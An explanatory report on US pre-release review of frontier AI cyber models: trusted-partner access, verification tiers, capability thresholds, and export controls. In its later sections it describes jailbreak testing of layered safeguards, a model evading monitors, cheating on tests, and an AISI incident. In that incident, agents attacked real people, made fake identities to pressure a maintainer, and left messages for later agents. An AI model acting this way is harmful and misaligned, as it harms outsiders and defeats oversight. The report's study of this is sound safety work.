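In June, officials responded to worrying models by asking OpenAI for a limited preview and imposing export controls on Anthropic. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again, according to Forlini. The order does not prescribe either response, and no one has reported that the framework explains how officials would choose between them. A developer that volunteers a model for review cannot rule out export controls like those imposed on Anthropic.

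### Attempts to obtain the framework

The order does not require the White House to publish the framework. When reporters asked for it in August, the official who had confirmed it was complete said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios. The White House still had not released it on 10 September, CBS News reported.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal records. It sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were participating and what legal authority the framework had (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

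The government's first response came quickly, but nearly all of its 132 pages were blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, found almost nothing in them except that science adviser Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the discussions.

In September, the two sides reached an agreement on producing documents. The administration nevertheless declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, it instead sent Protect Democracy an index of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it was withholding in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the index lists:

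- A seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, three days after Trump called off the first signing. The government cites this as its record on the framework's legal authority.
- Twenty-eight records, 46 pages in all, dated 25 June to 17 September. They are emails, and one Commerce Department letter, telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a covered model.

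The index is the best public evidence about the framework because it comes from the government. It confirms that a short, finished text existed by the deadline. The earliest emails date from the day before OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began, and clearance for named partners fits Sam Altman's memo better than the White House's later statement that no permission was required.

The government cited a national security exemption, among others, to withhold the framework, and argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage". The national security exemption protects classified information, but the official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or only parts of it may be classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims as of 6 November.

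No public evidence shows that the government has revised the framework. The index lists only the 31 July version, although a White House official told Axios that work with companies to implement the framework was continuing. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on safety standards, including independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Neither the accord nor the planned board filled the gaps in the review process.

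### Models reviewed since the order

On 21 July, while the agencies were still writing the framework, Google said it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. The clearest case since then is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model before release. He called the review "a productive process" and said that although it was voluntary, "we of course did it."

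Astra's release followed the order's sequence. After the government's review, OpenAI released the model on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access program. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the government used its full 30 days before the Daybreak release, it received the model on 4 August, the day of the White House meeting on the framework. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published the actual date.

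Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.6. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the government had not asked the company to change anything. Altman had said that the GPT-5.6 talks led to "many changes". OpenAI may have learned what officials wanted and dealt with it in advance, since it had already slowed Astra's release to add safety testing and blocked the most advanced cyber capabilities in the versions it released. Alternatively, the second review may have been less demanding. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right without the government's findings.

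The government does not publish a list of the models it has reviewed, so outsiders usually learn of a review only when a company mentions it. Reviews or partner approvals seem to have continued after Astra's launch, since the last of the withheld emails is dated 17 September, two weeks later. The emails may concern either a different model or Astra's restricted cyber capabilities, which OpenAI had reserved for a small group of trusted testers.

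## How companies and users are admitted to early access

Two kinds of permission control who can use a frontier model's full cyber capability. Trusted partners get a new model before general availability, and the US government has a say in who they are. Verified users get a model that refuses less security work, whether the model is new or already public, and the developer usually decides alone who qualifies. Developers publish detailed rules for verified users, but the government has published almost nothing about trusted partners.

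### From a list of names to an open account

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 shows how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. OpenAI proposed customers, officials responded, and OpenAI opened the accounts.

OpenAI has not said how it chose the organisations for the preview, and its announcement offered no way to apply. Quartz (2026) reports that large corporate customers were among those who most often got early access before the government became involved. A company with no existing relationship with OpenAI therefore probably had little chance of being chosen. The final list had about 20 organisations, a figure The Stack credits to Bloomberg.

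Officials appear to have answered mostly by email, judging by the records that the government withheld from Protect Democracy. No published document gives the proposed customer a role in this exchange or requires anyone to tell a company that officials rejected it.

If Sam Altman's memo was accurate about the government approving customers, a partner needed both the government and OpenAI to agree. OpenAI still had to switch on the models for each partner, and it could have left out a customer that officials had cleared.

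Anthropic's customers went through a different process that same week. The company had taken its newest models offline on 12 June, so officials were deciding who could regain access to Mythos 5. The Commerce Department cleared the model for a limited group in a letter that Fortune (2026) dates to 26 June. DW put the group at more than 100 companies and institutions, and Anthropic described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". This letter may be the Commerce Department letter listed among the withheld records. Neither the companies nor the government has explained why one model went to 20 organisations and the other to more than 100.

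### What the government has published about choosing partners

The only published criteria for early access are two aims in Executive Order 14409. The order lets developers and the government jointly choose partners to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure".

These aims rule out very few applicants. A power company, a maker of hospital software and an antivirus firm could all claim to strengthen critical infrastructure, and almost any software company could claim to promote secure innovation. Officials who can admit only 20 or 100 organisations need a way to rank applicants, but the order does not provide one.

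Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on the code of any partner it added to Project Glasswing in June "could be catastrophic", and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners were vendors whose software other organisations rely on. Giving scarce access to vendors is sensible because one repair by a vendor can protect all its customers, but it also means most organisations have to wait for someone else to fix their software.

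The government has not published any of the following:

- **Eligibility rules.** An applicant cannot find out what size, sector or security standards officials expect.
- **The list of partners.** Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that the list was still a mystery to the public and much of the industry. In October the government refused to release the emails that name the partners.
- **The treatment of foreign companies and governments.** The order neither admits nor excludes them.
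- **A deadline for answering.** The order's 30 days limit how long the government can have a model before partners get it. Officials have no set time in which to answer a proposal for a partner.
- **An appeal.** The order contains no procedure for one.

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Because so little has been published, a company that is left out cannot tell whether it failed a security test, the developer never proposed it, or officials preferred another company.

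### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the June order had called for. It collects reports of flaws from across industry, checks them, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the patches. It also tries to stop several organisations from scanning the same software. The White House (2026) said this work had already begun. The Treasury and CISA are among the agencies that manage Gold Eagle, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

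Three days after the announcement, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would have a second, more powerful role. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which organisations could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity program, would need explicit government approval, and one source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of giving it. Quartz described this more cautiously, as something the program "would" do.

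The White House disputed this. According to The Next Web, an official replied that the administration does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The White House had said much the same about GPT-5.6.

Official documents do not give Gold Eagle any role in choosing partners. The order sets up the clearinghouse in section 2 and deals with trusted partners in section 3. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's note, treats the two as separate and finds that the July announcement did not affect the rules on model access. But Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, notes that the announcement did not identify the AI developers that would supply models or the infrastructure operators that would see the results.

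CNBC's source may still have been right about how the work was organised. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA have leading roles in both parts of the order, so the same officials could have handled software flaws and partner lists together. Who gets the models also matters to the clearinghouse, because those organisations will find many of the flaws it has to process.

The evidence is stronger for the wider claim that the government was clearing partners. The withheld emails start on 25 June, almost three weeks before the White House announced Gold Eagle, so officials were already clearing partners without it. The main uncertainty is which office did this later.

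Anthropic has since acknowledged a government role in part of its program. On 21 August, it wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it was expanding access through Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". On 6 October, it announced that Glasswing members would move to the highest tier of its verification program, where it reviews every applicant together with the government. Its rules mention no government role in the two lower tiers, and OpenAI's rules for Daybreak describe only OpenAI's own review. Unless officials influence the lower tiers in ways the companies do not disclose, they either never took over all these decisions or had a smaller role by the autumn.

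### Organisations outside the United States

Foreign organisations had good access to these models in the spring. In May, OpenAI began giving verified European organisations access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, according to UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

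The Commerce Department's ban on foreign nationals followed ten days later. When the department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations that the government had approved, Newsday reported. A European company could therefore have joined Glasswing to use Mythos Preview at the start of June and been ineligible for its successor at the end of the month, even if the company's own security had not changed.

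The developers' current rules are less restrictive. Anthropic has published no requirement that applicants to its program be American. OpenAI warns that Daybreak "isn't available in every region", but its help page does not list the regions. Neither company's rules alone determine whether a foreign organisation can become a trusted partner for the next model, because the government also has a say.

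### How developers verify security professionals

A request to find a way past a hospital's login page looks much the same whether it comes from the hospital or a criminal. Developers therefore block some security work for ordinary users and check the identity and purpose of anyone who wants fewer restrictions. OpenAI describes its version, Trusted Access for Cyber, as an "identity and trust-based framework".

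Being turned down for one of these programs restricts a user less than being left out of a preview. Anthropic explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Any customer can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards, and vetted users can get Mythos. By contrast, a company not on the GPT-5.6 list in June could not use the new models at all until July.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

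| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Attacking systems with the owner's permission, developing attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
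| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Government role in review | None mentioned | None mentioned | Joint review |

An individual applicant needs an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe the work they plan to do.

Red Team Access also requires evidence of professional standing. An established testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one must be at least a year old, have public information about its services, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check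 in an independent source, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Checks on an applicant's security depend more on trust. Organisations "attest" that they have protections such as multi-factor authentication and, for the higher tiers, background checks on staff. Anthropic does not say that it inspects each applicant to confirm this. A careless company could pass the identity check and still let an attacker steal an employee's login.

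Anthropic also monitors users after admitting them. This matters because an applicant can describe an honest purpose and later use the model for something else. Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days, and people review activity that automated systems flag. Some customers who were already exempt from data retention can remain exempt. The company can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a policy violation.

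OpenAI has two Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work such as examining malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Red is for advanced security testing and vulnerability research, and is open only to approved organisations. Organisations approved for Red still need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor may favour a large security company over a small hospital that needs help just as badly. OpenAI does not publish how it weighs these factors, so its decisions are harder to predict than Anthropic's. It also warns that buying a product or signing a contract does not guarantee access.

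OpenAI's rules for individuals are more exact. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. If someone fails verification, support staff cannot overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it. This could leave an honest applicant with no way to correct a mistake. OpenAI has already apologised for a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed the affected users' access and asked them to apply again.

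Verification may also help an organisation get new models early, since some Daybreak organisations got GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI's other customers. Applying to Daybreak may be the closest thing to applying for OpenAI's next preview, but OpenAI does not promise early access to everyone it approves.

### An example: a hospital's security contractor

Suppose a regional hospital in the United States pays a small security firm to test its patient record system. One of the firm's testers is an Indian citizen who works in its US office, and another is a German citizen who works from Munich. The firm wants to use the best available model. The published rules give it these answers:

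| Question | Trusted partner for a new model | Anthropic's verification program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies? | No published procedure | The testing firm | The organisation that will use it |
| What must it prove? | Only two broad aims | Listed credentials for Red Team Access | General factors, with no fixed list of credentials |
| Can it work for a client? | No published rule | Yes, with a separate approval | Partly answered |
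| Can foreign staff take part? | No published rule | No nationality rule | No nationality rule, but some regions are excluded |
| How long does a decision take? | No published deadline | Published targets for the likely tiers | No published target |
| What happens after a refusal? | No published appeal | It can reapply after seven days | Retry rules for individuals, but none stated for organisations |

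The firm's work fits the order's aim of protecting critical infrastructure. But the order's instruction to CISA about helping rural hospitals refers to operators, not their contractors, and does not specify where either should apply. The firm would also fall far short of the 100 million people that Anthropic had in mind for most of its new Glasswing partners. In practice, the firm would have to persuade a developer to propose it, and officials would then have to agree.

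Anthropic's program has much clearer rules. When an organisation uses outside testers for Red Team work, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply. The firm would need Red Team Access to attack a hospital's record system, but only Defense Access to confirm flaws that someone else had found. Protecting the hospital would not by itself qualify the firm for Specialized Access.

The firm's tier would cover work on its own systems but not the hospital's. To work on the hospital's systems, it would need a second approval as a "managed service", under which its staff use the model and the hospital receives only finished work that they have reviewed. It cannot apply for this until Anthropic has approved it for a tier. If Anthropic met its targets, Defense Access and the second approval would together take about nine days, and Red Team Access and the second approval about three weeks. The GPT-5.6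 preview lasted 13 days, so a firm that applied for Red Team Access on the first day of a similar preview would probably get both approvals only after general release.

OpenAI's rules on client work are less clear. They let a user test someone else's system with explicit permission, which the hospital could give, but they also restrict Daybreak to internal use and forbid extending it to customers or "customer-facing workflows". The most natural reading is that the firm's staff could run the tests and give the hospital a report, but could not let the hospital use the model. But OpenAI directs companies with "externally facing workflows" to a separate partner program, so the firm would need to ask which rule applied before starting.

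Eligibility is least certain for the two foreign testers. Under its identity rules, Anthropic accepts photo ID "from most countries". A business application identifies the organisation and the person applying, but Anthropic does not ask for a passport from every employee who will use the model. The Indian tester could therefore be eligible under the published rules. The German tester could be too, if the service is available in Munich and the firm's controls cover remote work. For Red Team Access, both would have to be on the team named in the application and meet the tier's security requirements.

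This also means Anthropic may not know which of a firm's approved users are foreign nationals. If the government imposed another ban like the one in June, Anthropic might again have to cut off many more people than the order covered. The firm's contract with the hospital could then depend on a restriction that is not in the rules the firm followed to get access.

The hospital could avoid some of these problems by using a product that includes Mythos. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's own code and suggests repairs, without letting the customer prompt Mythos directly. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos into tools that hospitals already use. But a hospital that buys its patient record system from a vendor may have little code of its own to scan, so it would still depend on the vendor to find and fix the most serious flaws.

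## The tests and safeguards that decide when access widens

Before a developer opens a model to more users, it tests how much harm the model could do and how well its safeguards would prevent that harm. OpenAI has published a lot of detail on both, for GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer and for GPT-6 Astra in September. The results of the government's own tests, including the classified benchmark, remain secret.

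### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. If tests show that a model has the ability, the developer must put certain protections in place before going further. Writing the threshold down in advance makes it harder for the developer to justify skipping those protections once it has a finished model to sell.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model rated High removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which appear in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

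1. Without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them (code that turns a flaw into an attack), at every level of severity.
2. Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could cause harm before release. Neither rating forbids release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The company also writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

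### Why OpenAI rated Sol below Critical

Sol easily reached High. It solved 96.7% of a set of hacking puzzles that OpenAI had chosen because an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, rarely solved them.

Ruling out Critical was harder, because OpenAI had to show that Sol lacked a capability. It gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-protected programs and let it pursue many leads in parallel, sometimes for days. In Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, and in Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit. A building block might be the ability to read or change part of a program's memory. An attacker usually has to link several of them to take over a computer through its browser. Sol never produced a complete working chain on its own.

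According to OpenAI, Sol searched widely enough but was poor at choosing which leads to pursue further. It still got further than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had only managed to crash the program with one memory flaw, while Sol used the same flaw to gain some control over the program.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested Sol separately on current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the nine hardest. Irregular rated Sol's attacking ability as equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5's. That is a weak reason for holding Sol back, since GPT-5.5 was already on sale. OpenAI's own tests showed a larger improvement, with Sol scoring close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

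OpenAI warns that its test results are a lower bound, since better tools or more time might reveal more ability. Later results partly support this. In September, Sol scored 34 out of 226, or 15%, when Irregular ran the same group of tests, compared with 10% in June, although the number of challenges had also changed. In August, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised security model, to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could have combined them to break out of the browser's protective sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

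OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. The first Critical condition counts only what a model can do without human help. That is a sensible way to measure autonomy, but it may understate the danger from skilled attackers, who can provide that help themselves.

### Sol's safeguards and the attacks on them

OpenAI gave Sol four main layers of protection:

1. **Trained refusals.** OpenAI trained Sol to turn down prohibited requests even when users disguise their purpose. Sol can still teach security, debug code and help a person look for flaws. It should refuse to develop malware for indiscriminate use or to run long automated attacks on other people's live systems.
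2. **Live filters.** Automatic classifiers check the conversation as Sol writes. A new type looks at patterns of activity inside the model for signs that it is about to produce something harmful, and can pause the answer.
3. **Review by a larger model.** A reasoning model reads the flagged conversation in context. It either blocks the answer or lets it continue.
4. **Account review.** Automated systems, and sometimes people, look for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations. OpenAI can then tighten the account's filters, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban the user.

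To test these layers, OpenAI hired outside experts and used over 700,000 GPU-hours for automated attacks, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. The automated attacks were meant to find universal jailbreaks, which bypass the safeguards for many different requests.

The best jailbreak found barely reduced Sol's hacking ability. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes. That last result applies only to this jailbreak. OpenAI expects that others exist and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

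On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the filters caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 81.6% of high-risk cyber cases. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker has to get past the filters repeatedly. If five harmful steps each had an independent 18.4% chance of getting through, all five would succeed about once in 4,700 attempts. But the chances are not independent, because a trick that works once will probably work again, which is why universal jailbreaks worry OpenAI much more than ones that work for a single request.

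### What the preview could measure

The June preview tested whether the safeguards blocked legitimate work, as well as whether they prevented misuse. OpenAI can't easily check in-house that legitimate users can work, in its words, "reliably and efficiently", because only real users can report when the filters wrongly block them.

About 20 vetted organisations could provide that feedback. They could reveal much less about misuse, because they had little reason to attack anyone and criminals were not given access. That evidence had to come mainly from the hired experts and the automated attacks.

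OpenAI's announcement set no target for the preview, such as a maximum share of legitimate requests that the filters could block, so outsiders can't check whether the models passed. The risk ratings were the same at the end of the preview as at the start, so a lower estimate of Sol's capabilities can't explain the wider access. OpenAI must have become more confident in the safeguards, or officials more comfortable after CAISI's tests, or both.

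### Why a Critical rating did not keep Astra from customers

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI slowed the release to add protections, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating.

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas or direct its research. Astra had source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two main results:

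- Astra built a complete attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.
- In a well-protected operating system, Astra found unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges, all within 12 hours.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it may have seen some of the flaws in its training data. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%, so Astra did improve on Sol, although its perfect ExploitBench score was inflated.

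Irregular's results fit the Critical rating less well. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, far more than Sol, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, which may explain some of the difference from OpenAI's results. OpenAI took the cautious option and applied the higher rating anyway.

OpenAI planned to give paying customers access to Astra only a few days after its first release on 3 September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the first stage as a chance for businesses to fix their vulnerabilities. Sol, a less capable model, had spent 13 days in preview. But OpenAI had already delayed Astra before anyone outside the company could use it, and the first release came 27 days after the August warning.

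During that time, OpenAI worked on the risks that people would misuse Astra and that Astra would take harmful actions nobody had asked for. In tests of attempts to bypass cyber refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that seems to go beyond the user's instructions.

For some API requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation, and a harmful action may happen before it responds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was much less likely than Sol to break security rules on its own, so the release relied heavily on the model's good behaviour.

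### Access to functions as well as models

Customers with access to Astra may not be able to use all of its capabilities. At launch, the standard version could review code for security problems and write patches, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it would refuse to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. Verified users in Daybreak Blue would get more of these security functions after a small group of testers had received them.

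OpenAI measured how much this permission matters. These are the shares of requests that each model completed, in per cent:

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5 | 90 | 2.4 | 92 |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8 | 66 | 7.4 | 76.9 |

For these tasks, a user's permissions mattered far more than the choice of model. A security tester with Sol and Daybreak Blue could do much more than one with Astra and a standard account, even though Astra was better at hacking.

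The difference is even larger for the most sensitive requests. With Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced cyber work. GPT-5.6-Cyber had a lower risk rating than Astra. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026) reports that this model, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95% of advanced requests in OpenAI's testing.

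Restricting functions is much less disruptive than withholding a whole model, because most customers never need an exploit. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work and that the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to security. Restricting functions also relies more on filters. Only about 20 organisations could have used a way around Sol's filters during the preview, whereas any customer could use one found after general release.

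Anthropic makes the same division by selling one model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which differ in what customers are permitted to do. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for Mythos for biomedical research as well as security work. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Anthropic released both on 9 November, without first limiting Fable to a small group. The arrangement depends on Fable's safeguards, because anyone who bypasses them is using the same model as a Mythos customer. Anthropic had added a new filter to Fable 5 before bringing that model back in the summer.

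Google instead limited access to a whole model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked it first on its index on 28 October, when only selected users had access (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). A top score on a general index is weak evidence of cyber capability, so it does not explain why Google restricted the model.

### The government's part in each release

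The government's involvement ranged from a direct request in June to no confirmed role in October:

| Release | Who got it first | Known government role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | About 20 organisations | Asked for the limited preview, received the partners' names and tested the model |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Organisations in Daybreak | Reviewed the model before release and, according to OpenAI, asked for no changes |
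| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | Selected users | None confirmed |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | All users for Fable, approved organisations for Mythos | Helps review applicants for the highest Mythos tier |

A White House official said that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release" of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By that account, OpenAI decided on the delay and then told officials.

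The government's role is less clear for the other two releases. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it said it was working more closely with the US government on testing before release. Officials may therefore have tested the 5.2 models, but that general commitment doesn't establish that they did. Google DeepMind's May agreement allows CAISI to test unreleased models, but it doesn't show that CAISI tested Carbon or that anyone in government asked Google to limit it.

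### What happened when the UK tested models without filters

The cyber thresholds are not designed to catch the kind of failure that occurred in a British government test in late July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions by the models against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

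In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to persuade people to run harmful files and left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It has found no resulting real-world harm.

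The test conditions were very different from ordinary use. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the intended route as unworkable. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote that under these conditions the attacks were "entirely unsurprising".

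The conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, since AISI also saw it in some runs with correct instructions. But they mean the results cannot predict how often customers would see it. AISI had left the internet connection open, so the incident was not an escape from a sealed test environment.

Sol had been on general sale since 9 July, more than two weeks before the first of these actions. In testing before its release, Sol went beyond users' wishes in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, according to OpenAI's preview report. Sol also cheated unusually often on software tests run by METR, an independent evaluator. These tests revealed the tendency, but there is no public sign that they predicted attacks on outsiders.

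Short reviews can easily miss rare behaviour. AISI ran Sol 35 times and saw unauthorised actions in one run. If that were the true rate and the runs were independent, a reviewer who ran the test ten times would miss the behaviour about 75% of the time, and would need about 104 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures are rough because one case is little evidence, and the runs may not have been independent, since some agents used material that others had left behind.

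The incident also shows why a cyber rating alone is not enough to decide when to widen access. The High and Critical thresholds measure what a model can do, while AISI's finding concerns what a model did when nobody had told it to attack outsiders. OpenAI's tests of Astra in September covered both. In a simulation based partly on the July break-in at Hugging Face, Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that a lack of failures in such tests does not prove a model will be reliable elsewhere.

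Testers who switch off a model's filters need their own safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. Government reviewers face the same problem whenever a developer gives them a model with its safeguards removed.

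## The legal powers behind government requests and their limits

Executive Order 14409 left officials' powers under other laws intact. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, restricting exports of both models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

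The order applied immediately, and it covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. An email address and a credit card don't reveal citizenship, and business customers would have been even harder to check. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents. A foreign contractor could therefore use Fable without ever logging in to Anthropic. The government can impose civil fines even for accidental violations of export rules, and deliberate violations are a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

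The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable found several flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same material to other models. Less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

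If those tests were sound, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used other models. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the administration had not publicly explained its reasons. Officials may have worried less about these particular flaws than about what else someone could do by bypassing the safeguards, since Fable was Mythos with stronger ones.

### How the models came back

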